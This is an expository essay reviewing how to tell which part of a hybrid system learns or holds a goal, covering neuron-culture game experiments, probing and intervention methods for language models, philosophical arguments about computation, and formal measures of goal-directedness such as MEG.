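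The separate results for each assignment are more informative. When the team swapped left and right but kept "forward" in place, agreement still rose from 33% to 41%, and the trend was about two thirds as steep as the real one, so most of the improvement was in moving forward. Zhou and colleagues think the cultures learned to move forward at the right moments, and found that forward moves led to reward more reliably in later episodes. But a general tendency to move forward could explain part of this. Every episode used the same random seed so that the food appeared in a predetermined way, and a habit that happened to suit that arrangement would have raised the score each time.

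### Selection and the search outside the dish

Picking out the best results afterwards can create the appearance of learning. If each culture's behaviour merely drifted at random during a trial, the cultures that drifted towards better play would get the highest totals, and those that drifted towards worse play would get the lowest. The best group would then show a rise and the worst group a decline, as in the table. The trend in the best group also becomes about half as steep when the group widens from the top 1% to the top 10%.

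However, Zhou and colleagues combined results from several cultures for each setting, so chance drift is less likely to have determined the ranking. They also report that learning reappeared when they applied the chosen settings to different cultures in different sessions. It would help to fix the final 12 settings in advance and publish every trial, good or bad, from a new set of cultures.

The outer search should count as learning too. By the definition above, the encoder learned between trials, because its response to the same odour value changed lastingly and performance improved. The team also changed the readout. In the first stage, the stimulated region and the regions that decided the action were on opposite sides of the chip. This worked poorly because neurons covered the chip unevenly, so the team moved the stimulated region to the centre. The composite that navigated best resulted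 from a search program, some redesign by engineers and whatever changed in the cells. Freezing the interface isolates the cells' contribution only within a trial.

Even within a trial, the culture's starting state is uncertain, because effects of the previous settings may have carried over. Cultures rested for two minutes between trials, the same as between episodes of one trial. The team varied the order of the settings so that carry-over would not favour any of them, but acknowledged that they could not rule it out. They also avoid the word "memory", and without a test after a longer break, it is hard to say how long the changes lasted.

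Zhou and colleagues compared the cultures with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm in which a neural network learns to estimate the future reward of each action. They tried about 9,500 settings for the DQN. Given the same number of steps, the cultures scored 1.18 times as high as the DQN in one long episode and 1.25 times as high over five short ones. The DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to match the cultures.

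This is less impressive than it sounds, because 150 steps is very little for a neural network that starts from nothing. The task also has only three possible inputs and three actions, so a table with nine entries could represent the choice. The team left out such simple methods because they considered them a poor comparison for complex learning, so we don't know whether the cultures would beat one. The comparison also measures how quickly the whole system improved, so it cannot show which part learned.

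Most of the authors work at Cortical Labs, which makes the device. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but it makes independent work more valuable. A group at Dresden University of Technology used the same type of device for *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, in which a frozen decoder had to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

With the best combination of encoder and decoder, accuracy was 91.9% before feedback and 95.6% with it. For the other four combinations it fell, in one case from 85.9% to 62.1%. All the results came from a single culture, and each figure is from the best session for that combination. The best combination was tested in 55 sessions, and the other four in 13 sessions combined. The Dresden results clearly show that a culture's responses can change so that a frozen decoder decodes them less accurately, but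 they are only weak evidence that feedback can change the responses so that it decodes them more accurately.

### Does the feedback matter?

Zhou and colleagues used the same feedback procedure in all their experiments, so they could not test whether the cells improved because of it. Brett Kagan and colleagues had already varied the feedback in the Pong experiment, known as DishBrain, which they published in 2022 as *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*. They found "apparent learning" within five minutes of play, but not in control conditions. Further experiments showed that structured feedback in a closed loop was important for improvement over time.

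According to *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the experiment, the researchers decided beforehand which area of the culture would receive signals from the game and which would move the paddle. Misses led to unpredictable stimulation. Kagan explains the result with the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that neural systems act to make their surroundings predictable. On this theory, the cells would learn to avoid misses because the stimulation that follows is unpredictable.

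A much simpler mechanism could produce the same outcome. Suppose the two-lamp substrate can follow any of four rules: give response 1 to both lamps, give response 2 to both, give each lamp its correct response, or give each lamp the other's correct response. After a success, nothing happens. After a miss, a jolt resets the substrate to one of the four rules at random. Only the correct rule never leads to a miss, so the substrate eventually settles on it, after four misses on average if it starts with a wrong one. It has learned by the definition above, because its response to the same lamp has changed permanently and the score has improved. Yet it predicts nothing, and its rule for changing does not refer to lamps or points. The experimenter's decision about when to deliver the jolt supplies all the information about success.

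We don't know whether neurons in a dish work like this, but the example shows how little a part needs in order to learn. It may not even need to be alive. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, mentions a study in which hydrogels improved at Pong when researchers connected them to the game. Either gels can learn in this minimal sense, or Pong scores improve too easily to be a good test of learning. In both cases, a rising score is poor evidence for anything special about neurons.

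The published dispute about DishBrain was mostly about language. Thirty researchers signed *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which described a "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community". They objected to the word "sentience", thought the DishBrain paper oversold its results, and pointed to earlier work it had not cited.

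Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant "sentience" to be deflationary. The word has a technical definition in the theory they use, much as "surprise" refers to a quantity in information theory. They accepted that the introduction had left out relevant earlier work and suggested that future papers include glossaries. A later paper, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, cites them as an example of people who use "sentience" to mean only responsiveness, without implying experience.

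If "sentience" means only that, much of the disagreement disappears. An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre (2022) when the paper came out accepted that the neurons had changed their responses, and called these "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". The critics reasonably objected to the word, since most readers would take it to mean the ability to feel. But agreeing on a definition would not show which part of the system had learned Pong.

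### Organoids with an algorithm as trainer

In a 2026 *Cell Reports* paper, Robbins and colleagues gave the feedback a more active role. They worked with mouse cortical organoids, small three-dimensional clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. The task was cartpole, in which a controller has to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. An episode ended when the pole tipped more than 16 degrees.

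First the team stimulated each neuron they could identify and measured which others responded. They then used these measurements to choose two neurons for input and two for output, preferring pairs with strong direct connections. If an organoid never balanced the pole for more than 10 seconds in the first cycle, the team picked different neurons. Much of the starting competence therefore came from human selection.

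Training signals went to a separate group of neurons. They came only between episodes, and only when average performance over the last five episodes fell below the average over the last twenty. The team compared three conditions in cycles of 15 minutes:

- no training signal;
- stimulation of five randomly chosen training neurons;
- "adaptive" stimulation of a pair of training neurons, which a reinforcement-learning algorithm chose because stimulating them had previously preceded improvement.

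In a preprint from December 2024, organoids reached proficiency in 2.3% of cycles without training signals, 4.4% with random ones and 22.8% with adaptive ones. Proficiency meant matching the top 1% of results from the best random controller in simulation. The small difference between random signals and none was statistically significant. A signal with no specific content can apparently help a little if it comes at the right time, as in the two-lamp mechanism.

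UC Santa Cruz (2026) announced higher success rates of 46% with adaptive training and 4.5% with random training. The 46% seems to come from a different training schedule. According to the University of California's *Organoid Training System and Methods*, a page about the team's pending patent, organoids exceeded 45% when they received adaptive training continuously, but reached 23% in experiments that alternated between conditions. The fairer comparison is therefore between about 23% and 4.4%.

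Even this comparison is imperfect, because the random condition stimulated five neurons at a time and the adaptive condition only two. Some of the difference in results could come from the number of neurons stimulated. Stimulating random pairs would have been a better control.

Both the organoid and the algorithm probably learned. The algorithm built up a record of which pairs of neurons to stimulate, and its choices improved the results. But it sent nothing while the pole was upright. The pole's angle went to the input neurons, the tissue responded, and the output neurons moved the cart. If the organoid balanced the pole for longer with the same input and output neurons, the tissue's responses had presumably changed. In the Doom project, by contrast, the trained encoder chooses the pulses throughout the game, so what the algorithm has learned helps to produce every move.

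## Reading goals from internal states

A rising score can show that some part of a composite learned, but not that any part holds a goal. Researchers have looked for goals more directly, by training probes on a substrate's internal states. A successful probe may be offered as evidence for three different claims:

- Decoding: a probe can work out the goal from the states.
- Representation: the states stand for the goal, and not for something that merely goes along with it.
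- Use: the system relies on this representation when it acts.

The two-lamp example shows how a goal can be decodable without being used. If we add a switch that decides whether a move scores by matching the lamp or by going the opposite way, and the substrate passes on the switch's position along with its usual response, a probe can decode the current goal perfectly. But if the readout always matches the lamp regardless of the switch, this information has no effect on behaviour. Without the switch, a probe would have nothing to decode, because a goal that never changes gives every training example the same label.

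Representation is harder to define. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for calling a model's internal state a belief. The state should be true where one would expect the system to be right, fit with related states, occur across many subjects, and guide the output. On a similar account, a desire should dispose the system to act in ways that would bring about what it desires if its beliefs were true. Both definitions require the system to use the state, so decoding a state is not enough to show that it is a belief or a desire.

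Friedman and Duede also think probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from similar states, such as acceptance. A defence lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that the client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance also guides action, and the way to distinguish it from belief is to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what changes. Similarly, a probe trained to detect true sentences may instead detect sentences that experts widely believe, since the two labels agree on almost every example.

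### When the probe does the work

A small nonlinear network used as a probe can decode the XOR of two bits with perfect accuracy even if the substrate only passes the bits along unchanged, because the probe can compute the XOR itself.

This problem is general. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the states preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. For example, if a language model has just read a text map of a maze and its states preserve the map, a strong probe could find the shortest route by itself and report a plan that the model never made. The rest of the model might be unable to extract that plan from the same states.

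### A rock that computes everything

Philosophers have taken this worry to its limit by asking what happens if the mapping from physical states to computational ones can be anything at all. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton (a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them). Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument for automata without inputs, which runs as follows:

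1. Outside influences keep changing an ordinary object, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice.
2. One can therefore divide a rock's history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages, s1 to s7, that share no states.
3. Take an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Say that the rock is in A during s1, s3, s5 and s7, and in B during s2, s4 and s6.
4. The rock then goes through ABABABA, exactly as the automaton would.
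5. If that is enough to implement the automaton, the rock implements it, and the same method works for any other automaton without inputs.

John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar, as Shagrir recounts in *computation implementation cognition*. Searle's premise is that physics does not determine which states count as symbols, so an observer has to assign them. He concluded in The New York Review of Books that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". If that is right, an observer is free to label a rock's states as beliefs about a chessboard and a desire to win.

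Chalmers replies that the object must do more than go through the right states once. Whenever it is in a state labelled A, however it got there, it must move to a state labelled B. Putnam's rock fails this requirement in two ways. Slightly different weather at 12:03 might have put the rock into a state with no label, so even the transitions it made were not reliable. Most automata also have rules that a particular run never uses, such as "C leads to D", and Putnam's mapping gives the rock no state for C.

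Chalmers then shows that this reply is not sufficient. An object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it still implements every automaton without inputs. The clock supplies dependable transitions, and the unused dial settings supply spare states for the rules that this run never reaches. Chalmers concludes that theories of mind need a richer class of automata, whose implementation strongly constrains the object.

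Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, in which every open system, over a limited time, goes through the sequence of states in a given run of a program. This may matter for consciousness if consciousness depends only on what actually happens. It matters less for goals, because a claim that a system is pursuing a target is partly a claim about what it would have done if the target had been elsewhere, and a single run does not determine that.

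Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, asks how much of a computation is done by the mapping between physical states and a program's inputs and outputs. One can number a waterfall's possible starting states from 1 to n, choose a program that gives a different output for each input, and label the end state that follows from state i with the program's output for i. Under this labelling the waterfall computes the program. But to get chess moves from it, someone must turn each board position into a starting state and read a good move from the end state, and almost any procedure for doing so would have to solve the chess problem itself. Aaronson conjectures that any chess program that consults a waterfall could play equally well without one, using similar time and memory.

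The conjecture is unproved, but it suggests that the mapping should be too weak to solve the problem alone. Complexity theorists already follow this rule when they ask which efficiently solvable problems are hardest. They translate one problem into another using very little memory, because a more powerful translator could ignore the second problem and solve the first directly. The same reasoning favours simple probes. A linear probe cannot compute XOR from two bits, so if it finds XOR in a substrate's states, something before the probe must have computed it.

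### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to use its internal state for each word to classify the word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. They trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so the probe had to memorise them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

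| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large nonlinear probe learns random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer made it more selective and barely reduced its accuracy.

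The substrates also differed more in selectivity than in accuracy. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a version whose context-processing layers had never been trained, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained version. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained version relied more on recognising individual words.

Later work found faults in the method. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control tag never varies, so the best control probe just memorises each word's tag. They proposed keeping the real task and altering the representation instead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its new method reached 74.48% on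 random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe, although other tests showed the opposite. A representation that makes words easy to identify helps with the random tags, but the selectivity calculation assumes that it doesn't.

Researchers also tried measuring the probe's complexity directly, or counting the bits needed to describe the labels with the probe's help. None of these methods became the accepted solution. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity in its original form, and recent studies adapt it to the shortcuts a probe could take in their own experiments. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which states from a model's chain of reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by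 detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

### Changing the state and watching what follows

The labels in that study came from interventions, which provide evidence that a probe alone cannot. Suppose a probe reads a certain pattern as "the target is on the left". If researchers replace that pattern with the one for "on the right" and the system turns right, its behaviour depends on the pattern.

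But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions can fall into Putnam's trap too. The paper examines a common way of testing whether a network implements an algorithm. Researchers run the network on two inputs and use a trained, reversible map to convert its internal states into new variables. In one run, they replace the variable thought to matter with its value from the other, convert the result back into internal states and let the network finish. The test counts as a success if the network's output changes as the algorithm's would.

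Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm can be mapped onto any network that solves the same task, under fairly mild assumptions. They also found such maps in practice. In one task, the model has to name which of two people in a sentence receives something from the other. With a strong nonlinear map, randomly initialised language models passed the intervention test 100% of the time, although they could not do the task.

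Restricting the maps to linear ones helped, because these came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, roughly following its real ability. Testing on names that had not appeared in training also helped, because the nonlinear map then failed. Sutter and colleagues don't think this settles the matter, since some information may be encoded nonlinearly and a linear map would miss it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, noted that nobody had yet found a clear case of a nonlinearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Another method, activation patching, avoids the trained map by copying whole states from one run into another.

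### A language model in a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined probes, behavioural tests and some patching. They gave a text map of a grid to GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The map showed walls, the model's position and a goal square. At each step the model reasoned and then moved up, down, left or right. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 and from open floor to mazes.

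The model made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls, but reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference. It reliably fetched a key when a locked door blocked the way. When the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games, competed with the goal in the prompt.

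The search for an internal map used activations recorded just before and just after the model's reasoning. A probe received these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted the cell's contents. Repeating this for every cell gave a decoded map of the whole grid. On 11×11 grids, a nonlinear probe was right for 75.7% of cells and a linear one for 39.1%. The nonlinear probe usually marked several cells around the true goal. Its single best guess for the goal's location was on average less than two steps away, even on the largest grids.

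Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but the linear probe may have failed because of its design. It added a weighted sum of the activations to a weighted sum of the coordinates, so a change in the activations shifted the score for "goal" equally in every cell. Such a probe has little ability to detect whether a cell's coordinates match the goal's, even if the model stores the goal's position as two plain numbers. When the team trained probes to predict the distance to the goal, which involves no cell coordinates, the linear probe did about as well as the nonlinear one. Training a separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test.

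After reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to decode. The team trained a decoder to predict up to ten moves at once, so that it could not guess later moves from its own earlier predictions. The best decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after it. Activations from before reasoning worked better for predicting the first five moves together, with all five correct 7.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid towards the next action.

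They compared these figures with random guessing, which would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time. This baseline is easy to beat because routes through a grid often continue in the same direction, and a decoder could learn such patterns even if the activations contained no plan. They report no control task and no probe on an untrained network. Their main check was to vary the decoder's size. They argue that a decoder that solved the maze itself should improve as it grows, yet the two-layer version often beat the four-layer one. But the larger decoder may have overfitted the 3,000 training routes.

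The team also tested whether the model's moves suited the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on that map, compared with about 87% on the real grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map, which Arghal and colleagues interpret as sensible action on a mistaken belief. That may be true of some moves, but in open areas two of the four directions are often optimal, so many wrong moves would count as right even on a map with random errors. Scoring the moves on maps with equally large but unrelated errors would show how many.

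The patching experiments tested directly whether the model uses the map that the probes had read. The team moved the agent or the goal on 7×7 grids so that the two versions had no optimal moves in common, then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer changed the chosen move in none of 456 runs, even at the positions just before and after reasoning where the probes had read the map. Copying all layers at once did change the move when done at the tokens describing the grid or just before the answer. In a control where the copying should not have changed the move, the move stayed the same in all 144 runs.

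Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is almost like giving the model a different grid, so the change in its move is unsurprising. The single-layer result does not prove that the model ignores the decoded map either, because other layers and positions still carried the original information. Arghal and colleagues accept that they have not shown a causal link between the decoded representations and behaviour.

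Decoding the location of a goal square is also different from decoding a goal. The probes recovered the square's location, which the prompt had already stated. A model told to avoid that square would need the same information. To decode the goal, researchers could keep the grids the same, vary the instruction between "reach" and "avoid", and test whether a probe can distinguish the two instructions from the activations. They could then swap the relevant activations and see whether the model switches between approaching and avoiding the square.

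### Beliefs that have to update consistently

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, restrict interpretations in a different way. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the true state of the world. It receives signals that depend on that state and has to choose actions that maximise expected reward. An ideal agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule.

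Biehl and Virgo start from a machine with internal states m, inputs i and outputs ω(m). An interpretation consists of a model of how the hidden world works and a belief ψ(m) for each state. If input i takes the machine from m to m′, then ψ(m′) must equal the result of updating ψ(m) on i by Bayes' rule. This must hold for every state and every input that is possible under the model, including inputs that never arrive, so it covers unrealised cases, as Chalmers required.

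For example, suppose a lamp is permanently on the left or the right, and a sensor reports its side correctly 80% of the time. A machine counts the "left" reports and subtracts the "right" ones. If the odds start even, each "left" report multiplies the odds that the lamp is on the left by four, so counts of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to beliefs of 50%, 80% and 94% that it is on the left. An observer who assigned 60% to a count of 2 would break the rule. Now suppose the counter cannot go above 2. Another "left" report should raise 94% to 98%, but the machine stays in the same state. Given the same sensor, the only consistent beliefs for this machine are completely certain from the start and never change.

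To count as solving a POMDP, the machine must also act optimally on its beliefs. Its output ω(m) in state m must equal π*(ψ(m)), the action that the best policy π* for the chosen reward assigns to the belief ψ(m). Biehl and Virgo give an example in which the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the output switches when the state passes 0.1188. If the state is interpreted as a probability, it updates correctly, and 0.1188 is the optimal switching point for a decision problem with a known solution. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as such a machine together with the POMDP used to interpret it.

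This test is demanding when the problem is fixed. It excludes approximate reasoning and requires observers to know exactly how the machine works, which they do not for a neural culture. But observers may also choose the problem, which allows any deterministic machine with finitely many inputs to pass. They can define the hidden world as an exact copy of the machine that receives the same inputs, and set the reward to 1 for whatever output the machine gives in that state and 0 for any other. The machine then has perfectly accurate beliefs and always acts optimally.

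Different combinations of beliefs and goals can also produce the same behavior. A two-lamp composite that always matches the lit lamp could want to match it and know which lamp is lit, or it could want to move away from it and be wrong every time about which one is lit. Both interpretations are consistent, and Biehl and Virgo allow both because they require an agent's model of the world to be consistent but not correct.

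Biehl and Virgo point out that a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which its states influence the hidden world, although these "actions" exist only in the interpretation. The two-lamp substrate without its readout is an example. One observer can interpret response 1 as the belief that the left lamp is lit together with the action "move left", and response 2 as the same for the right. Another can keep the beliefs but swap the actions. The first interpretation fits the goal of matching the lamp and the second fits the opposite goal, and nothing in the substrate is a reason to prefer either.

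## Attributing goals from behaviour

Looking inside the two-lamp substrate gives no reason to attribute one goal to it rather than the opposite. Another approach is to test how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has a goal. An observer can apply this test to a neural culture, a decoder or a whole composite without knowing how any of them works.

### The intentional stance

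*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance is to work out the result from the thing's composition and the laws of physics. The design stance is to assume that the thing will work as its designer intended. For example, anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring from its setting, without knowing whether it contains gears or a chip. The intentional stance is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires.

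Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in abundance really has beliefs and desires. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) applies the term "intentional system" to any system that the method predicts, "whatever its innards".

Dennett responds to the objection that this is too generous by arguing that the method adds no predictive power when applied to a lectern. We could suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it stays put. But we already knew that it would not move, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. In chess, by contrast, there are many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen good ones, so assuming that the opponent wants to win rules out most of them.

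Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but Dennett holds that how well it works is a matter of fact. He had written in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it, which might suggest that whether it has goals depends on how ignorant the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict Wall Street particle by particle and would have no use for beliefs or desires. Dennett answers that they would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker could order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements, and the market would react the same way to all of them.

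Dennett's thermostat resembles a substrate that engineers can connect to different encoders and readouts. The same control mechanism could regulate the temperature of a room, the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so it is hard to justify saying that it has beliefs about heat. But suppose it could also recognise shivering people, infer from a map that it was probably somewhere cold, and buy its own fuel. It would suit hardly any other job, and its states would have practically only one sensible interpretation. By this standard, the two-lamp substrate, which suits opposite goals equally well, has almost no goal of its own. Neural cultures that engineers can connect to Pong, Doom or a robot dog also look more like the simple thermostat, unless they reorganise to suit each new connection.

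### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs x and outputs y, then compares two kinds of description. A "device" description is a rule that relates outputs directly to inputs, while an "agent" description is a function that the system tries to maximise, with some rate of error.

Let M_d(y | x) be the probability of the recorded outputs under the device descriptions, averaged over all of them and weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand. Let M_g(y | x) be the same for the agent descriptions. If the two kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

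P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

A falling stone is poorly described as an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since describing it as an agent is about as simple as describing it as a device. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is well described as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is short, while describing it as a device takes a huge list of weights. That network only reacts to the current position, so on this account a fixed input-output rule can count as an agent.

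Orseau and colleagues tested the formula on a triangle moving through a maze with four balloons. Each possible agent wanted to reach one of the balloons, and each possible device chose a direction from its last move and what was in front of it. The formula strongly favoured a device when the triangle ran in circles, and favoured an agent by about 900 to 1 when it went straight to a balloon. It still favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the formula favoured a device if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, and an agent if they could switch.

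The result therefore depends on which explanations the observer considers, as the two-lamp example also shows. Suppose the composite matches the lamp in ten rounds out of ten, five with each lamp. If all error rates are equally likely beforehand, the device descriptions give this record a probability of 1/36, because they use a separate probability for each lamp. An agent that wants to match has only one error rate, which gives the record a probability of 1/11. The probability is the same for an agent that wants to mismatch, because its error rate can be close to 100%. With these two goals, the probability that the composite is an agent is 36/47, or about 77%. If the observer also considers the goals "always move left" and "always move right", it falls to 62% for the same record.

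### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure of how goal-directed a policy is, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It compares the predictions that follow from a goal with random guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

π is the system's actual policy, and U is the utility function, which gives a number to each outcome and represents the goal that the observer is testing. D stands for each decision, Pa_D for the information it depends on, and |dom(D)| for the number of options. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The candidates π′ are the "maximum entropy" policies, which are the most random policies that achieve each possible level of average utility. Using the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the system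 beyond its goal and its level of success.

For a single decision, these candidates choose option d in situation s with probability proportional to exp(β · E[U | d, s]). β represents how reliably the system pursues the goal, from zero for random choice to infinity for perfect choice.

In the paper's main example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if not. The calculation then goes as follows:

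1. The candidate policies move towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β).
2. The candidate that best predicts this mouse has a probability of 0.8, which requires β = log 2.
3. The average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50.
4. For random guesses, it is log ½ = −0.69.
5. The difference is 0.19 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural).

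A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score log 2, or 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two options.

MEG is best understood as the strength of the evidence that behaviour is directed at a goal. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a small grid, the MEG of the best policy for reaching it fell, because a larger area is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the behaviour is directed at it.

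MEG is zero for any outcome that a system cannot affect. This partly answers an objection from Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), who imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A wandering mouse does not count as an ideal cheese-seeker there, even though every path is equally good for getting cheese, because its MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the zero score, but object that it would be the same however the mouse behaved.

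### Measuring the two-lamp system in three places

To apply MEG to the two-lamp example, an observer must choose which variable is the decision and treat everything else as the environment. Drawing that boundary raises its own problems. Let U be the score, and suppose the composite scores every time.

| Place | Information available | Decision | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate | Which lamp lit | Response 1 or 2 | log 2 |
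| Readout | Response 1 or 2 | Move left or right | log 2 |
| Composite | Which lamp lit | Move left or right | log 2 |

The system has two options in each place and always takes the one that leads to a match. The hypothesis that it is maximising the score therefore predicts its behaviour perfectly, and all three get the maximum MEG. The encoder would too, as would a wire that carried the signal between parts. MEG does not show which of these is the agent, because it only measures how closely a part's output follows what success requires, given the rest of the system.

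Errors in the substrate can make the results differ, but the differences don't help locate the agent. If the substrate gives the wrong response in a random tenth of rounds, MEG falls to 0.37 for both the substrate and the composite. It remains 0.69 for the readout, which still makes the best possible use of the responses it receives. The readout then counts as more goal-directed than the composite it belongs to, even though its rule is only two lines long.

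If the substrate makes no errors but someone reverses the readout, every move fails. The substrate's MEG is still log 2, because its responses now lead to the worst result as reliably as they led to the best before. A candidate policy with an infinitely negative β predicts them perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this feature because a policy that always fails is as unlikely to be an accident as one that always succeeds.

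*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also suggests a signed variant, which multiplies MEG by the sign of E_π[U] − E_random[U], so a policy that does worse than random choice gets a negative value. Reversing the readout then changes the substrate's value from log 2 to −log 2, even though the substrate is the same. The values for the readout and the composite change in the same way. The signed variant is better for distinguishing success from failure, but it doesn't locate the agent. It also makes clear that the substrate's value describes how well it fits the readout.

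### Every system has some goal

So far the observer has chosen which goal to test. If any goal is allowed, one always fits. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* for systems that receive inputs and produce outputs, possibly random ones, in discrete steps. They describe a system's supposed beliefs and goal as an imaginary environment that sometimes gives off a success signal, which the system may not receive. The system counts as pursuing the goal if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success in that environment. The imaginary environment need not resemble the real one, because it represents what the observer takes the system to believe.

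Every system passes this test for some environment. In an environment where success never happens, for example, all policies are equally good, so all of them are optimal. Requiring the system's policy to be the only optimal one excludes such cases, but every deterministic system still passes, because the observer can imagine an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour ends all chance of success. A two-lamp composite that always moves away from the lamp can therefore be described as an optimal agent that believes a single match would end all chance of success.

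Systems that behave randomly fail this stricter test, because a random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones that would do just as well. But they can pass if observers allow for limited abilities. Suppose a driver has to turn off at the second of two identical junctions and cannot remember passing the first. Always turning off and never turning off both fail, but choosing at random sometimes works, so the best policy without memory is random.

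McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and see it as a challenge to methods like that of Orseau and colleagues. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), contains the proofs and questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. However, Orseau and colleagues ask whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a device does, not whether a goal could explain it, and the theorem leaves their question open. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy is maximally directed towards its own actions if any utility function is allowed. They therefore let observers measure MEG for chosen outcomes, such as getting the cheese, instead of for the actions.

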